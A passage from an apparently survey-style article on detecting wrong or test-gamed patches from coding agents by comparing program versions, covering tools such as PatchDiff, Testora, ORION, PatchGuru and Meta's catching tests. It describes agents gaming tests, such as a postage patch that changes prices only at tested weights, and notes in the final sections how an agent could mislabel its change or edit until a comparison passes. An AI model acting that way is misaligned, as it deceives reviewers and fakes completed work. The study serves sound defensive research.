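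Some of the planted faults may have escaped for the same reason. Suppose a patch sets an array limit one too high. It might stop the reported crash, which involved an index far outside the array, but still allow a write just past the end. Comparing the programs only on inputs that don't cause a crash would not reveal this. Sarker and Lahiri propose generating more inputs that trigger the vulnerability, which would help catch both this mistake and the gamed patch.

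Real agents also write patches that stop a crash without repairing its cause. In one example from *PatchBench* (2026), a compiler packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the virtual machine that ran the compiled code later crashed. The developers corrected the compiler, but the agent added a check to the virtual machine at the point where it crashed. With the agent's patch, the program can still produce malformed output from inputs that never cause a crash. The old program had the same fault, so comparing the two on those inputs would not expose it.

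*PatchBench* found that 81% of the patches from OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol modified a function on the crash stack, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. This suggests that agents tend to work where the crash appears. That is often the right place for a repair, so the 81% isn't a rate of bad patches. The DEEPDIFF experiment included only vulnerabilities whose fix was in the same function as the fault, so it provides little evidence about cases like the compiler one.

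The planted faults are more informative about gaming that damages working features. An agent that stops a crash by rejecting all input, whether on purpose or by mistake, leaves the same evidence as the wrong OpenSC patch. An agent that is only trying to pass the tests has no reason to limit the damage to inputs that a comparison would miss, so the 64% recall is a rough guide to how often a comparison would catch such damage, at least for small patches to a single function. That figure could be far too high for an agent that tries to hide the damage in rare cases.

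Dristi and Dwyer's experiment doesn't cover deliberate gaming either. Their prompts contained the program and the instructions but no tests, so the 202 wrong rewrites that passed the tests were unintentional mistakes.

### Separating intended changes from regressions

Sarker and Lahiri examined DEEPDIFF's 24 false alarms by hand and attributed 29% of them, which would be about seven, to its rough way of comparing writes. Most of the others were presumably real changes that the developers made on purpose.

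One such change is in another OpenSC patch. The old code read through a block of data in a loop. For each entry, it subtracted the entry's length plus one from the amount of data left. If the entry's length equalled the amount left, the result should have been −1, but the variable couldn't hold negative numbers. It wrapped around to a huge positive number, and the program read past the end of the data. The developers corrected the length check, but they also added a condition that could stop the loop earlier. This changed the result for some inputs that had never caused a crash, so the comparison flagged the patch.

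Sarker and Lahiri tried to filter out intended changes by asking the model for stronger evidence. Their most successful rule required it to describe at least one difference visible from outside the program and explain why the old behaviour was right. The false alarm rate fell from 18% to 13%, while recall fell only from 64% to 62%. The rule removed about seven false alarms but missed about five more wrong patches.

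Requiring several predicted differences reduced both rates further, but it missed too many wrong patches to be an improvement overall. Having a separate model judge whether each divergence was intended did not improve the balance between missed patches and false alarms either. All of these methods used the code, the patch and the input. A written description of the developers' intended change might have helped more.

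### What a flag means when most patches are good

A false alarm rate of 18% sounds tolerable next to a recall of 64%. But how often a flag is right also depends on how many of the patches are wrong to begin with, which is called the base rate. If b is the share of patches that are wrong, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In the DEEPDIFF experiment, 251 of the 385 patches (65%) were wrong, and about 161 of the 185 flags (87%) were right. The share of flags that are right depends on how many patches are wrong, so it would be much lower for a team whose agent usually writes good patches.

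Suppose the agent submits 1,000 patches and 5% of them are wrong. The comparison flags 64% of the 50 wrong patches, which is 32, and 18% of the 950 good ones, which is 171. Only 32 of the 203 flagged patches, or 16%, are wrong.

| Wrong patches per 1,000 | Total flags | Flags that are right | Share of flags that are right | Wrong patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 203 | 32 | 16% | 18 |
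| 200 | 272 | 128 | 47% | 72 |
| 500 | 410 | 320 | 78% | 180 |

The flags are still useful at a base rate of 5%. A reviewer who checks only the flagged patches looks at about a fifth of the total and finds almost two thirds of the wrong ones. Each flag comes with an input that shows the difference, which should make the check quicker. But when five flags in six are false alarms, reviewers may start to dismiss them without looking. The 797 patches that weren't flagged would include 18 wrong ones, or about 2%.

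The rule that required an observable difference would produce about 155 flags, of which 31 (20%) would be right. That is only a small improvement. Flagging only patches with at least 12 predicted differences would catch eight of the 50 wrong ones. This stricter rule raised no false alarms in the experiment, but the experiment included only 134 acceptable patches. By the 3/n rule, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 2.2%, or 21 false alarms among the 950 good patches.

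At this base rate, reducing false alarms would raise the share of correct flags more than improving recall would. If the false alarm rate were halved to 9%, about 27% of the flags would be correct. With perfect recall and the original 18% false alarm rate, 23% would be correct, although no wrong patch would get through.

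## Audits of accepted patches against a human-written fix

Unlike a comparison with the old program, a comparison with a version that somebody has already repaired can reveal a fault that the agent left in place. Several research groups have used repaired versions to audit patches that had passed their tests, first patches from automated repair tools and later patches from coding agents.

### What a third program adds

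A tester who has a trusted human-written fix can run three programs on each input: the old version, the fix and the agent's patch. If the fix is right, the tester can tell what the patch did from which outputs match.

| Programs that agree | What the patch did on this input |
|---|---|
| All three | Preserved the old behaviour, as it should |
| Fix and patch only | Made the requested change |
| Old program and fix only | Caused a regression |
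| Old program and patch only | Left out the fix |
| None | Changed the behaviour, but to a wrong result |

With only the old program and the patch, a missing fix would look the same as preserved behaviour.

This comparison easily exposes the gamed postage patch, which charges the new price only at 600, 750 and 900 grams. The patch gives the wrong price at 497 of the 1,000 possible weights, so comparing it with a correct program at ten random weights has a 99.9% chance of revealing a difference. The tester doesn't need to know which prices should have changed.

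*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patch that left out a required change. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. The old program showed the button to users with permission to change records. Because copying creates a record, the issue asked for the button to depend on permission to add records instead. The agent's patch required both permissions.

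| User's permissions | Old program | Human-written fix | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| Add only | Hidden | Shown | Hidden |
| Both | Shown | Shown | Shown |

The patched program behaves differently from the old one only for users who can change records but not add them, and that difference was requested in the issue. Only the comparison with the fix shows that users who can add records still don't get the button.

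A human-written fix seldom exists outside benchmarks. Wu and colleagues' November 2026 audit of 33 studies of benchmarks and patch checking lists possible substitutes: explicit contracts, tests derived from the requirements, checks that existing behaviour is preserved, and review by a maintainer. Most of these require somebody to write down or judge what the program should do. A team could also give its agent issues that its developers have already resolved, and compare its patches with the developers' fixes. That would estimate how often the agent's accepted patches are wrong, but it wouldn't check any new patch.

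### Audits of repair tools

Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, used the old program, the patched program and the human-fixed program. Their tool, DiffTGen, generates inputs that run the changed code and keeps those on which the old and patched programs give different outputs. It then compares those outputs with the human-fixed program's output to determine which is right.

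In one example, a Java function that turns text such as "yes" into true or false crashed on the text "tru". A repair tool changed a condition elsewhere in the function, which stopped the crash and made the tests pass. DiffTGen found that the patched function also returned true for "@es". The old program and the human fix both return false, so this is a regression.

Xin and Reiss ran DiffTGen on 89 patches from four repair tools. They considered 79 of the patches likely to be wrong. DiffTGen found tests that exposed 39 of those and left the other 40 unresolved.

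DiffTGen discards every input on which the old program and the patch agree, and uses the human fix only to check the rest. It would therefore miss the invented `kernS` patch, which differs from the old program only on the formula in the issue. To catch such a patch, a tool also has to compare it with the human-fixed program on inputs where the patch and the old program agree.

Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, compared patches with human-written fixes. They generated tests from the human-fixed program, recorded its results as the expected ones, and counted a patch as wrong if it failed any test. They decided against generating the tests from the old program because those tests would treat its faulty behaviour as correct.

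The 638 patches came from 14 repair tools and covered 117 real Java bugs. Earlier researchers had labelled 381 of the patches wrong, and the generated tests exposed 274 of those (72%). EvoSuite's tests exposed 248 and Randoop's exposed 118, with some overlap, although Randoop had generated 21 times as many tests. DiffTGen exposed 143 of the same 381 patches. Wu and colleagues caution that the choice of inputs may not explain the whole gap, because the methods also had different time limits and compared different things. For example, DiffTGen compared only output values, whereas the generated tests also detected crashes and other errors.

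The tests' success depended heavily on the program. They exposed only 9 of 37 wrong patches in the Closure project, where many functions are private or need elaborate inputs that the generators could not easily produce.

### Mistakes in the labels and in the fixes

Earlier researchers had labelled the other 257 patches correct, usually by reading them. Sixteen of them failed the generated tests. Ye and colleagues examined all 16 and concluded that ten were wrong, and the researchers who had originally labelled those ten agreed. Two of the ten added the right statement one or two lines too early, a mistake that a person reading the code could easily miss but that made the program run out of memory on some inputs.

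The other six disagreements were false alarms, and they had several causes:

- One test used a negative number for a calculation's accuracy, which makes no sense.
- Two patches raised the right error, but from a different function.
- One patch gave a result that differed only in the last digits, because the human fix looked up stored values for small inputs.
- Two patches differed from the human fix because of flaws in the fix itself. One of them was arguably better, since it reported an invalid value that the human fix silently ignored.

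Ye and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 2.3%, or 6 of 257 patches. But 160 of those patches contained the same code as the human fix, so they could hardly have behaved differently. Another 12 were wrong (the ten above and two that the researchers later found by hand). The false alarm rate among the 85 correct patches with different code was 7%, which is a better guide to how often the method flags a valid alternative.

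### PatchDiff

Coding agents change much larger programs, where a test may have to run through many functions to reach the patch. Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff to handle this. They used it to audit 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

PatchDiff first runs the project's tests on both patched versions and records the chain of function calls that leads from each test to the changed code. In each chain, the first function outside the test files becomes a target for new tests. Developers already test this function directly, so they probably care how it behaves. PatchDiff selects up to ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains.

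For each target, it gives the language model GPT-4o mini both patches, the relevant code and an example call chain from each version. The model has to explain how the patches affect the target and then write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It writes ten test files per target and has two rounds to repair tests that don't work.

PatchDiff then runs each promising test 20 times on each version and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once. This rule keeps evidence of intermittent faults, which DiffTestGen would discard as random variation.

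Wang and colleagues also ran every available developer test, including those that SWE-bench normally leaves out. This showed that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) broke something that worked with the human fix. In one case, CodeStory changed how Django encodes session data, but an existing function could no longer decode the result. PatchDiff's own tests found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human fix. Wu and colleagues worked out how the two checks overlap:

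| | PatchDiff found a difference | PatchDiff found no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the wider developer tests | 45 | 23 |
| Passed them | 215 | 594 |

Wang and colleagues treat all 68 patches that failed developer tests as wrong, so these patches can also be used to measure PatchDiff's recall. PatchDiff found a difference in 45 of them, a recall of 66%. Its recall may be lower for subtler mistakes that the developer tests don't catch, so the 594 patches that neither check flagged could include more wrong ones.

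### Wrong, correct or uncertain

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 diverging patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Half of the wrong patches had passed all the developer tests.

The uncertain cases mostly involved details the issue didn't specify. One issue reported that the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure for later use. CodeStory's patch prevented the crash by leaving out the figure's "canvas", the object that draws it, so the canvas was missing when the user loaded the figure again. With the human fix, the canvas was still accessible after loading, but the issue didn't say whether it had to be.

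If the 77 patches are representative, about 74 of the 260 diverging patches are wrong. Adding the 23 that only the developer tests caught gives about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of the 877. This estimate is closer to a minimum than a best guess, because it excludes the uncertain patches and any wrong patches that both checks missed.

The three agents resolved between 53% and 62% of the tasks, far fewer than newer agents do, so the 11% is not a good estimate for current agents. The kinds of mistakes they made are more useful here, because they help show how much a team loses when it has only the old program to compare against.

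| Kind of wrong patch | Number | Would the old program expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 11 | Yes, on a suitable input |
| Partial fix | 6 | Only if the wrong result has changed |
| Unnecessary change in behaviour | 3 | Probably |
| Clear coding error | 2 | If the old program handled the same input properly |

With suitable inputs, comparing the patched program with the old one would expose all 11 regressions. One of the unnecessary changes added duplicate entries to a list in Django, where the old program would show each entry once. One of the coding errors referred to an undefined error type in SymPy, which causes a failure only when the program reaches that line. Including the unnecessary changes and coding errors, the comparison could expose up to 16 of the 22 wrong patches.

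Comparing old and new behaviour could also reveal some partial fixes. In the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a clustering method stopped with a `TypeError` when a setting had a value between 0 and 1. After the agent's patch, some of those values caused a `ValueError` instead. The two versions differ on those values, and anyone who has read the issue can see that the method still fails.

So the old program could expose between half and three quarters of these wrong patches, or slightly more if partial fixes like the one in scikit-learn are included. A team would probably catch fewer, because PatchDiff's model had access to the human fix when it chose the inputs, and those inputs would be harder to find without it. A reviewer would also have to pick out the regressions from the changes that the issue requested. With only 22 patches, the shares could easily be quite different in a larger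 sample.

Another result supports comparison with the old program. In 21 of the 77 inspected patches, the divergence came from a change that only the agent had made, while in only four it came from a change that the agent had left out. Extra changes tend to alter the old behaviour, so comparison with the old program can reveal them.

### Stronger tests and newer agents

Yu and colleagues audited more recent agents by adding tests to SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote the tests with access to the issue, the human fix and the tests that came with that fix. It then added tests for relevant lines that the first set had not run. It also wrote subtly faulty versions of the fix that could pass the existing tests, and more tests to catch them. The human fix largely determines which results count as correct, though this method doesn't compare two programs directly.

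The top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025 had 11,041 submissions that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, so even a high score on the original tests evidently included some wrong patches.

Yu and colleagues' 19.8% lies between two figures from Wang and colleagues, who found that 29.6% of patches behaved differently from the human-written fix and estimated that 11% were wrong. The two studies used different agents and tests. Yu and colleagues also had no "uncertain" category, so they counted a submission as wrong if it failed any added test.

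Logic errors accounted for 47 of the 100 rejected patches that were sorted by cause, and incomplete fixes for 35. Comparing against the old program may therefore miss more of these patches than PatchDiff's results suggest, especially since some patches with logic errors, including the Django button patch, also left out part of the fix.

Some of the added tests were flawed. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the human fix. One issue concerned the testing tool pytest, which could crash when it displayed binary data. The human fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test rejected anything longer, although the issue set no limit.

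Yu and colleagues revised or removed such tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out all 53 tasks reduces the number to 1,683, or 15.2% of the submissions. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. For example, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone supplies a password that isn't already text.

### Comparing internal state in security patches

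The benchmark AutoPatchBench (Meta, 2025) tests patches for 136 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, partly by comparing them with human fixes. A patched program must first build and stop crashing on the reported input. It is then fuzzed for ten minutes, and the harness compares its internal state with that of the human-fixed program.

Because the agent and the human may have changed different functions, the harness finds where the call chains leading to the two changes meet, and compares the variables and returned values just above that point. It runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs. It also ignores any variable whose name contains "build" or "time", because such variables had caused false alarms.

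The models in Meta's experiment produced patches that stopped the crash for about 60% of 113 simpler tasks, but only 5% to 11% of the tasks ended with a patch that passed every check. To find out how reliable the comparison was, Meta had security experts help check 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing.

| Human judgement | State matched the fix | State differed from the fix |
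|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 7 | 32 |
| Correct | 5 | 0 |

The comparison caught 32 of the 39 wrong patches, a recall of 82%, and raised no false alarms on the five correct ones. With so few correct patches, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 45%. The reviewers also judged the patches against the same human fixes, so they may have shared some of the comparison's bias against other solutions.

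Even so, seven of the 12 patches that matched the fix were wrong, because nearly all the patches in the experiment were wrong. The 82% is higher than DEEPDIFF's 64% recall with the old program as the reference, but the two experiments used very different patches, so the human fix may explain only part of the improvement.

### Valid alternatives

A human-written fix is one acceptable solution, and others may be just as good. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches, 45 of which had different code from the developers' version. Different code often behaves the same, so comparing behaviour is fairer than comparing text. But comparing behaviour still penalises a patch that behaves differently in an equally acceptable way.

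OpenAI found flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, which shows that this problem affects ordinary benchmark tests too. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks OpenAI examined, and the review found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). Wu and colleagues point out that this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only tasks that its model had solved inconsistently. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the 500.

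Tests that handle the human fix correctly can still misclassify other patches. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs generated tests on many candidate patches. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the old code and passed with the human fix for 59.3% of tasks. For only 9.2% of tasks, they also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong. This standard is strict, and the labels came from the original benchmarks' tests, which also mislabel some patches.

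Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues discuss, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgements, and all five agreed on only 118 patches.

The objection is a good reason not to reject a patch automatically for differing from the fix, but a weaker reason to avoid the comparison altogether. False alarms were fairly rare in Ye and colleagues' audit, and among the PatchDiff cases with a clear verdict, wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by 22 to 4. The larger problem was the 51 cases that took up a reviewer's time without producing an answer.

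Comparing the old program, the human-written fix and the agent's patch could help a reviewer decide which differences to investigate first. In the SymPy example from the first section, only the agent's patch accepts a point with an imaginary coordinate, so the patch is hard to defend as a valid alternative. In the Matplotlib example, the old program crashes, the fix keeps the canvas and the patch drops it, so a reviewer would have to ask the project's developers whether the canvas matters.

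## Use on real code changes

In everyday development, a tester has no human-written fix to consult, only the old program, the new one and whatever the author wrote about the change. Most differences between the two versions are intentional, so developers would soon ignore a tool that reported all of them.

### Testora

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, the tool that DiffTestGen extends. Testora looks for the purpose of a change in the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. It prompts a language model for ten ordinary uses of the changed functions and ten edge cases, then repeats the request with only the patch's changes to the main source code, which gives up to 40 tests in all. The tests can call only public functions and need no expected results. Many just print what the code returns.

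Testora runs each test on both versions and keeps the tests whose output differs. It drops a test if both versions stop with an error, because the test has probably misused the library. It reruns the rest to rule out random variation. It then removes lines from the end of each test while the difference remains, so that developers get a short example.

A language model then reads the test, both outputs, the patch, the text of the pull request and the documentation of the functions involved. It answers five questions:

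- Is the difference noteworthy, or is it only something like a reworded error message?
- Could it come from randomness?
- Does the test use only public functions?
- Are the test's inputs legal?
- Does the new output match what the developer intended?

Testora reports a difference only if all five answers suggest a real and unintended change.

Two changes to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, show why a change's description matters. One was meant to let the function `differential_entropy` accept more kinds of arrays, but it also changed the function's result for a list of 14 whole numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The description didn't call for a different result, so Testora flagged the change, and SciPy's developers confirmed the bug and fixed it. The other change was meant to make `logsumexp` more precise, and it altered only the last few digits of a result. Testora accepted that difference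 as intended, whereas a simple check for equal outputs would have flagged both changes.

To measure the model's judgement, Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand and found that 25 were unintended. The table gives recall, the share of those 25 that the model flagged, and precision, the share of its flags that were right.

| Model | One question: precision | One question: recall | Five questions: precision | Five questions: recall |
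|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 91% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 72% | 69% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

When asked only whether the developer intended a difference, GPT-4o mini caught nearly all of the 25 unintended ones but raised about three false alarms for each. When asked five questions, it raised only about 11 false alarms in total but missed ten of the 25.

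In trials on hundreds of pull requests from four Python projects, Testora found 19 regressions that the developers had not noticed when they accepted the change. It also found 11 changes that had accidentally fixed some other bug, so a correct flag doesn't always mean something is broken. Pradel reported the 13 regressions that were still in the code, and by the time of the revised paper, *Testora* (2025), the developers had confirmed 11 and fixed nine. Each pull request took 12.3 minutes on average and cost $0.003 in model fees.

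The 60% recall applies only to differences that a test has already exposed, because a regression that no test triggers never reaches the classifier. In a separate run on 525 pull requests, Testora found a difference in 100 of them, and in none of the 160 from Keras. DiffTestGen was built to reduce the number of regressions that tests miss.

### How many regressions the tools miss

Counting the bugs a tool finds doesn't show how many it misses. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, measured this with 77 pull requests that developers of Python projects later identified as causing a regression. They added 77 "clean" pull requests, meaning that no identified bug fix had touched the changed lines within a year and two reviewers had found no evidence of a regression.

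They tested Testora and their own tool, ORION, with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. They also asked the same model and two coding agents to judge each pull request from its description, patch and comments.

| Method | Regressions flagged (of 77) | Clean pull requests flagged (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 reading the pull request | 14 | 5 |
| Codex | 14 | 10 |
| Testora | 18 | 16 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 13 |
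| ORION | 49 | 34 |

Testora flagged 23% of the regressions and 21% of the clean pull requests, so its flags barely distinguished the two. It did worse on the 94 pull requests within its normal size limits, where it flagged 6 of 41 regressions (15%) and 14 of 53 clean changes (26%).

This result is hard to reconcile with the real bugs that Testora found in its own trials. Part of the explanation may be that "clean" means only that nobody has noticed a regression. Testora found unnoticed regressions in its own trials, so some of its 16 apparent false alarms could be correct. But that doesn't explain why it missed 59 known regressions.

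A tool can also flag the right pull request for the wrong reason. Fu and colleagues compared the evidence behind each correct flag with the regression that developers had reported. The evidence at least partly matched the regression for 38 of ORION's 49 correct flags and 6 of Testora's 18. Counting only those matches, ORION found 49% of the known regressions and Testora found 8%.

ORION differs from Testora mainly in that, before generating any tests, it asks a model to list which behaviour of each changed function should stay the same and which should change. ORION then generates tests for the items on the list, and generates more for any items that still have no test.

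One regression came from yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos. Its developers wanted it to skip dead links to Vimeo videos in posts on the site Patreon, so they added a check on each link. The check couldn't handle the format in which the program stored these links, so it rejected working links too. Testora's tests focused on dead links because the description was about those. ORION's list included the requirement that posts with working videos behave as before, and a test of that item passed on the old version and failed on the new one.

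When Fu and colleagues had the model write tests directly from the patch, without the list, ORION's recall fell from 64% to 26%. Removing the list and the stated purpose from the final judgement lowered it only to 61%, within the normal variation between runs. So a description of the intended change helped much more with choosing inputs than with judging the differences those inputs exposed.

ORION had higher recall but raised false alarms on 44% of the clean pull requests. At that rate, if 5% of changes contained a regression, only about 7% of its flags would be right. When Fu and colleagues ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests from four projects, it gave only 28 warnings. Nine no longer applied to the current code. Maintainers have confirmed eight of the other 19 as bugs and are still discussing another. The two warning rates differ too much for either to reliably predict what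 another team would see.

### Checking that the requested change happened

Testora and ORION treat identical results as a sign that nothing is wrong, so neither can detect a change that the code's author failed to make. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can sometimes detect such an omission. A model reads the pull request and any linked issues, then writes rules about how the old and new results should be related. In the post office example, the rule would be that the new price is the old price plus $1. PatchGuru puts both versions of the changed function into one small program and checks the rules on specific inputs.

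One pull request was meant to fix a reported problem in the data-checking library marshmallow, whose check on web addresses rejected addresses of local files, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`. PatchGuru wrote a rule that the old version should reject such addresses and the new one should accept them. The rule held for lower-case addresses, but when PatchGuru tried `FILE:///etc/passwd`, both versions rejected it. A plain comparison would have found nothing because the two versions agreed, but the rule showed that the fix was incomplete. A similar rule, tried on a second formula, would expose the invented `kernS` patch.

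Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru and Testora on 400 pull requests that each changed a single function. PatchGuru gave 39 warnings, of which 24 (62%) were right. Seventeen of those were about faults in the code, and seven were about descriptions that misstated what the code did. Twelve of the code faults were new to the developers, who confirmed all 12 and have fixed 11. Testora gave 22 warnings, of which seven (32%) were right. PatchGuru missed five of those seven. PatchGuru took about nine minutes and cost $0.07 per pull request.

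Much of PatchGuru's precision comes from having a model review each broken rule before the tool reports it. Without this step, the tool gave 195 warnings, and Le-Cong and colleagues estimate that only 13% were right. Eight of the 15 false alarms that remained after the review came from unrealistic inputs. PatchGuru calls the changed function directly, so it can pass values that the rest of the program never would.

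A tool with good precision can still miss most bugs. Fu and colleagues also tried PatchGuru on their known regressions. It finished analysing 33 pull requests, 12 of which had caused a regression. It caught two of those 12 with one model and only one with another. ORION caught two of the same 12 with each model.

### Just-in-time tests at Meta

Another way to find out whether a difference was intended is to ask the person who made the change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for back-end software with hundreds of millions of lines of code. Generating many tests for every change would take too many resources, so a separate program first picks out changes that look likely to cause serious failures.

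Most generated tests are meant to pass on the new code and then join the suite to guard against later mistakes. Meta's "catching" tests are instead meant to pass on the parent, the version just before the change, and fail on the changed version. A test that does this is only a candidate catch, because the change in behaviour may not be a bug.

Becker and colleagues compare two ways of producing such tests. The first treats the change like a planted fault and asks a model for tests that tell the two versions apart, without trying to work out what the change is for.

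The second starts by inferring the purpose of the change from the code, title and summary. A model lists ways an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong, and the system plants each fault in a copy of the parent. It then generates tests that pass on the parent but fail on a faulty copy, and runs them on the real change. For the post office's price rise, one risk is that light parcels also become more expensive. The system would plant that fault in a copy of the old program, generate a test that requires a price of $2 at 300 grams, and check whether the agent's version passes.

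The study covers 22,126 tests, including several kinds that took no account of the change.

| How the tests arose | Tests | Candidate catches | Changes with a candidate catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed on the change by coincidence | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) | Not reported |
| Written for the parent, with no coverage requirement | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| Written for the parent, to increase coverage | 1,440 | 14 (0.9%) | Not reported |
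| Written for the parent, to detect planted faults | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
| Change treated as a planted fault | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| Purpose and risks inferred | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

Treating the change as a planted fault produced a candidate catch on 4.0% of the changes that got tests. Writing simple tests of the parent did almost as well, at 3.6%, but took more tests per change. Inferring the change's purpose and risks roughly doubled the rate, to 7.9%, with about half as many tests. This fits ORION's results, where knowing the purpose also helped most with choosing what to test.

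Most candidate catches were false alarms, so Meta built three automatic assessors to sort them. The first looks for fixed patterns. If a test fails because it requires the program to call a function an exact number of times, the assessor treats the failure as a probable false alarm. It treats a bug as more likely if a value flips from true to false although nobody edited the expression behind it, or if a change described as refactoring introduces new behaviour. The second assessor measures a single language model's confidence that the failure is unexpected, and the third takes the median verdict of several language models.

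Discarding the candidates that the language models scored lowest cut human review by about 70%. More than 98% of the dismissed candidates were false alarms. But Becker and colleagues point out that nearly all the candidates were false alarms, so a rule that dismissed every one could have been right as often. They believe the filter lost no real bugs, but they did not measure this.

The three assessors also agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict. Their judgements still carried some information, since all three were more likely to call a catch real on changes that engineers later rejected or abandoned. That pattern was clear only for tests from the workflow that ignores the purpose of the change.

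From mid-September to the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about candidate catches that looked real. Each message described the change in behaviour, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether the engineer expected it. Eight of the engineers (19.5%) confirmed a bug, and the team concluded that four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes without reading any test code.

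Eight bugs from 41 messages can't be treated as a detection rate, because the team had selected the 41 by hand from changes that already looked risky, and the test counts in the table come mainly from a later period. The biggest unknown is how many bugs the system missed. Becker and colleagues do not report how many changes without a candidate catch went on to cause failures, or how many real bugs the assessors or human reviewers filtered out.

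The number of missed bugs could be large. The workflow that treats the change as a planted fault looks for any difference in behaviour, but it found one in only 4% of changes, while DiffTestGen exposed differences in about four out of five pull requests. Meta's software may be much harder to test than a public Python library, but it is unlikely that 96% of the changes left behaviour unchanged.

### Ports and side-by-side running

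When developers port a program, meaning that they translate it into another programming language, the new version is supposed to do exactly what the old one did, so nobody has to judge whether a difference in behaviour was intended. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes porting part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, the web browser he founded. He used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to translate it from C++ to Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. The port took two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. He decided what to port and in what order, steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and had different models look for mistakes.

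The ported part reads a script and turns it into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that another part of the engine runs. Kling required the Rust version's bytecode to match the C++ version's byte for byte. This is stricter than comparing what the scripts do, because different instructions can produce the same result. It also checks branches that the engine compiles but the script never takes, because a mistake in translating them still shows up in the bytecode.

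The two versions matched on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep, comparing their output for every script the pages loaded. Ladybird (2026) reported in its February newsletter that the Rust version was on by default on all platforms.

To match the C++ version this exactly, the Rust code has to copy details such as how that version assigns temporary storage, and Kling acknowledges that the result doesn't look like normal Rust. He plans to simplify the code once the project is ready to retire the C++ version, but the team will then lose its reference program.

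The port shows that code written largely by agents can pass a very strict comparison. Kling doesn't say how many pages he visited or how many mistakes the lockstep mode exposed, so it's unclear how much the comparison caught that the tests missed.

A company can check a server in a similar way with live traffic. The old version still answers each user, while the new version receives a copy of the request and sends its answer only to a comparison tool, so users never see its mistakes. Live requests also partly solve the problem of choosing inputs, because the 3/n limit then applies to what users really send. After a million requests with matching answers, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than three in a million later requests would get different answers, provided they resemble the earlier ones. The check would probably still miss a fault that appears only on 29 February.

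The new version must not act on the copied requests, though. If both versions charged a customer's card, the customer would pay twice. The operator can connect the new version to a separate database and a fake payment service, but this may hide faults in how it uses the real ones. If the change is more than a port, live traffic will also keep producing intended differences, which somebody has to separate from the unintended ones. There are few published figures on how well live comparison works for agent-written code.

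### When the author wants to pass

None of this work tests the comparison against an author who is trying to get past it. The pull requests and Meta's changes came from ordinary development, and in the Ladybird port, Kling steered the agents towards an exact match and checked the result himself.

Testora, ORION and PatchGuru infer the purpose of a change largely from text that its author may have written. This is a weakness if the author is an agent trying to get its patch accepted. For example, CodeStory's SymPy patch sometimes skipped the check for imaginary coordinates. If the agent had described skipping the check as the purpose of the patch, a model could easily have classified the new behaviour as intended.

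The original issue is better evidence of what somebody wanted than the author's description of the change, because the issue exists before the agent starts work. PatchGuru reads linked issues but combines them with the author's description. Meta asks the engineer, which avoids some of this problem but depends on the engineer knowing how the program should behave. Someone who has left the work to an agent may not know.

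## When the agent can see or run the comparison

An agent that can run the comparison while it works can keep editing until no differences are left, so it doesn't have to rely on a misleading description. Users often want no differences, as in the Ladybird port. But an agent can also remove every reported difference without doing what the user asked.

### A perfect score without a library

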